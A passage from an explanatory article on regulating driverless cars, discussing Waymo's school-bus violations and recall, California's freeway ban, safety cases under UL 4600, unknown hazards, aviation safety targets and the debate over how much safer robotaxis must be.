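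Austin's public figures suggest some improvement. The district recorded 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school, then four in roughly six weeks of school up to late January. The weekly rate fell from 1.5 to 0.7, but chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in ten. The public figures are hard to reconcile with NHTSA's statement, since schools had recorded nearly all of the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta before the fix was complete. NHTSA may know of many later, unpublished incidents, or it may count them differently. Its totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

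Waymo's statement about citations is stronger evidence. If Austin issued none in about 20 weeks of school, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.15 a week, about 90 percent lower than in fall 2025. This comparison assumes that the buses' cameras, police enforcement and Waymo's routes stayed the same. A drop to zero would also point to changes made after January, since violations were still happening then. Waymo could therefore be right about its current cars even if the original remedy was inadequate.

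Waymo also claimed in December 2025 that the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The five other vehicles that passed the Austin bus make this plausible, but showing it requires a rate of illegal passes per school bus encountered.

According to Waymo's recall report, none of the violations led to a collision. But there were only 25 violations, so by the rule of three, the chance of a vehicle hitting a child during such a violation could still be as high as 12 percent.

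The recall system dealt with the first fault before anyone was hurt, which crash statistics could not have done. But it depended on a news report and on cameras that the buses already carried to catch human drivers. An equally dangerous fault around, say, blind pedestrians would not be recorded this way. Checking the fix was also slow, with NHTSA's inquiry into it coming more than 11 months after Austin's 20th citation.

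### What a permit adds

California acted faster on freeway construction zones. Waymo had resumed freeway service in July 2026, after its recall. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its freeway ban on November 11, five days after the last of the new incidents. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too.

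The difference is partly in who bears the burden of proof. In a federal defect case, NHTSA has to prove the defect, and the cars keep driving while it gathers evidence. Under California's order, Waymo has to show that its corrections work before its cars can return to the freeway. Rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a service without closing all of it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

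Approval in advance might not have caught either fault. An update introduced the school-bus fault long after the cars had entered service. A UN regulation on software updates requires manufacturers to consult the authority again if an update affects what it approved. But an official reviewing the August release would have had to foresee that a new way of predicting traffic would disrupt a feature for making way for buses, and Waymo's own engineers did not foresee that.

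### Arguing that a car is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, first published in 2020 and written mainly by Koopman, is the best-known standard for writing one for a driverless vehicle. It lists hundreds of matters that a developer must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessor to check the result. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles.

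The table shows part of an invented safety case for the claim that a robotaxi is acceptably safe around school buses.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes a stopped school bus | It did so in 9,990 of 10,000 recorded encounters | The recordings include few buses at dusk or in heavy rain |
| It stays stopped until the signals end | It never left early in 100,000 simulated stops | Engineers ran the simulations on the previous software release |
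| If it is unsure, a remote worker answers correctly | Workers scored 99 percent in training | A worker with a poor view answers "No" |
| The company will notice any failure | The car's log flags every early departure | A car that thinks the signals are off logs a normal departure |

The conclusion could be false even though each piece of evidence is reasonable. Waymo's August release invalidated the second claim, and the case of the worker in Michigan invalidated the third. Even if an assessor is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true is only about 81 percent, assuming the doubts are independent.

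UL 4600 tries to address this by attaching measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it would show that the claim is false. For the second claim, an indicator might be the number of early departures that bus cameras record. This count doesn't depend on how the car's software interpreted events, and in fall 2025 it would have contradicted the claim within weeks.

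A worse weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because those who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. An independent assessor can help, but only by looking for reasons to reject the safety case.

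### Hazards that nobody has listed

A safety argument can only address hazards that someone has thought of. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, classifies driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to harm. Engineers can test and correct the harmful situations they know about. To find the unknown ones, the standard calls for varied road tests, randomized simulation, and continued monitoring after release.

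The standard doesn't expect the unknown group to become empty. Its stopping rule for road tests puts a limit on how often the remaining hazards cause harm, at the cost of the long distances described earlier. Statisticians can also estimate how often new kinds of situation will turn up, using a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

**chance that the next mile brings a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / miles driven**

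The fleet in the earlier example meets an unusual situation every 1,000 miles, drawn from 100,000 equally rare kinds. In ten million miles it would see about 9,000 kinds exactly once. The formula then gives a rate of one new kind about every 1,100 miles, so nine in ten unusual situations would still be new to the fleet. A developer with that result would have good reason to keep testing, however few crashes there had been.

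The estimate covers only how often surprises will occur, not how severe they will be, and a surprise may be a harmless parade or a flooded underpass. It also assumes that future miles will resemble past ones, which is false when a fleet enters a new city or someone deliberately creates situations to confuse the vehicles.

### How aviation gets to one in a billion

For decades, airliner regulators have used failure-rate targets far too low to verify by testing. When they set the limit for catastrophic failures, serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one in 10 million hours, came from faults in aircraft systems. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

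Manufacturers use analysis to show that they meet the target. If three independent channels control a surface, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Engineers can measure each channel's failure rate without testing for a billion hours. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the channels fail independently. If a shared fault disables all three once in a million hours, the true rate is about 1,000 times the calculated one. Aviation rules therefore require manufacturers to search for common causes of failure, and forbid designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

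This arithmetic doesn't work for software, because three copies of one program share all its faults. Aviation authorities normally don't accept failure rate estimates for software. They instead require a development process whose strictness depends on how bad a failure would be, with requirements that engineers can trace to each piece of code and tests that exercise every decision in it. Engineers can't trace requirements through a neural network in this way, so driving software that learns from examples cannot easily follow the same process.

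The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the argument can fail even in aviation. Its software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would recognize and correct this within seconds. Crews in two aircraft could not, and 346 people died. After the first crash, in October 2018, staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fault, if left unfixed, could cause as many as 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The fleet kept flying until the second crash, in March 2019. The wrong assumption about pilots undermined the safety case, and a wrong assumption about remote workers would do the same for a robotaxi that relies on them.

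Aviation also learns from events in which nobody is hurt. NASA has run a confidential system for reporting them since 1976. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust.

Driverless cars already record their near misses, so the difficulty is getting companies to share the data. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 employees who worked with crash and near-crash data at such companies. The employees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The data were also expensive to prepare and could reveal how a company's software worked. Even sharing between teams in the same company could be contentious. Twelve people can't represent the industry, but the companies' behavior fits what they said.

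Protecting individual reporters, as NASA does, would not change these incentives. A closer model is the FAA program in which competing airlines pool flight-recorder data, and an outside nonprofit holds the data and removes names. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a similar program for cars, with universities as the intermediaries. They also suggest that companies share simulated versions of dangerous road scenes, so that competitors could test their own software without seeing anyone else's. If Waymo's school-bus scenes had been shared this way in October 2025, other operators could have checked their cars the same week.

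### How safe is safe enough?

Each of these systems needs a standard for judging the evidence, and people disagree about how high to set it. Kalra and Groves of RAND argued for early release in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives over several decades in all of the hundreds of scenarios they examined, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more.

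A simplified example shows why. Suppose automated cars take over driving that would otherwise cause 4,000 deaths a year. If they start 10 percent safer than people and improve steadily to 75 percent safer over ten years, they save about 17,000 lives. A country that waits for the better cars saves none of them. If the cars instead turn out 10 percent more dangerous than people and never improve, early release causes 4,000 extra deaths over the same ten years. On these numbers, early release saves lives on average unless the chance of the cars being more dangerous is above 81 percent.

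The example leaves out the chance that a few shocking deaths lead the public to reject the technology and lose its later benefits. It also assumes that cars improve because they are on the road. If developers could learn as much from simulation and supervised test drives, waiting would do less harm.

The larger problem is finding out whether a car is 10 percent safer. By the formula in Kalra's earlier report with Paddock, testers would need 51 billion miles of driving to have a fair chance of confirming a 10 percent lower death rate. At Waymo's recent pace, that would take about 300 years. A regulator who adopts the 10 percent rule is therefore relying on a forecast, and a few undetected rare failures could turn a 10 percent benefit into a loss.

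The best practical reason to demand a safety margin over human drivers is that a regulator can check a strict standard. The public also supports a margin. In a Chinese survey, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. The UK and UN standard of a careful and competent driver is also stricter than average human driving, although nobody has crash statistics for careful and competent drivers alone.

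Waymo's reduction of 85 to 99 percent in serious injuries on the streets where it has driven most meets the 75 percent standard and may meet the 90 percent one, so the two sides need not disagree there. Their dispute still matters for deaths, freeways, new software and companies that publish no mileage.

Koopman's objection to new concentrations of harm is separate, because it would stand however much safer the cars were on average. The school-bus violations injured nobody and left Waymo's crash rate unchanged, but they put the risk on children, who had no say in it. Someone who counts only total deaths would keep the cars running while engineers worked on the fault, whereas Koopman would count the repeated violations themselves as a failure.

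Austin's school district asked for a partial restriction, a pause of about eight hours on each school day. California's freeway order is also partial, since it bars the cars only from driving where they have a known fault. A pause like Austin's would add risk if passengers switched to human drivers, who crash more often and also pass stopped buses. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published the figures needed to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass stopped buses, so it is unclear whether the pause would have protected more children than it endangered.
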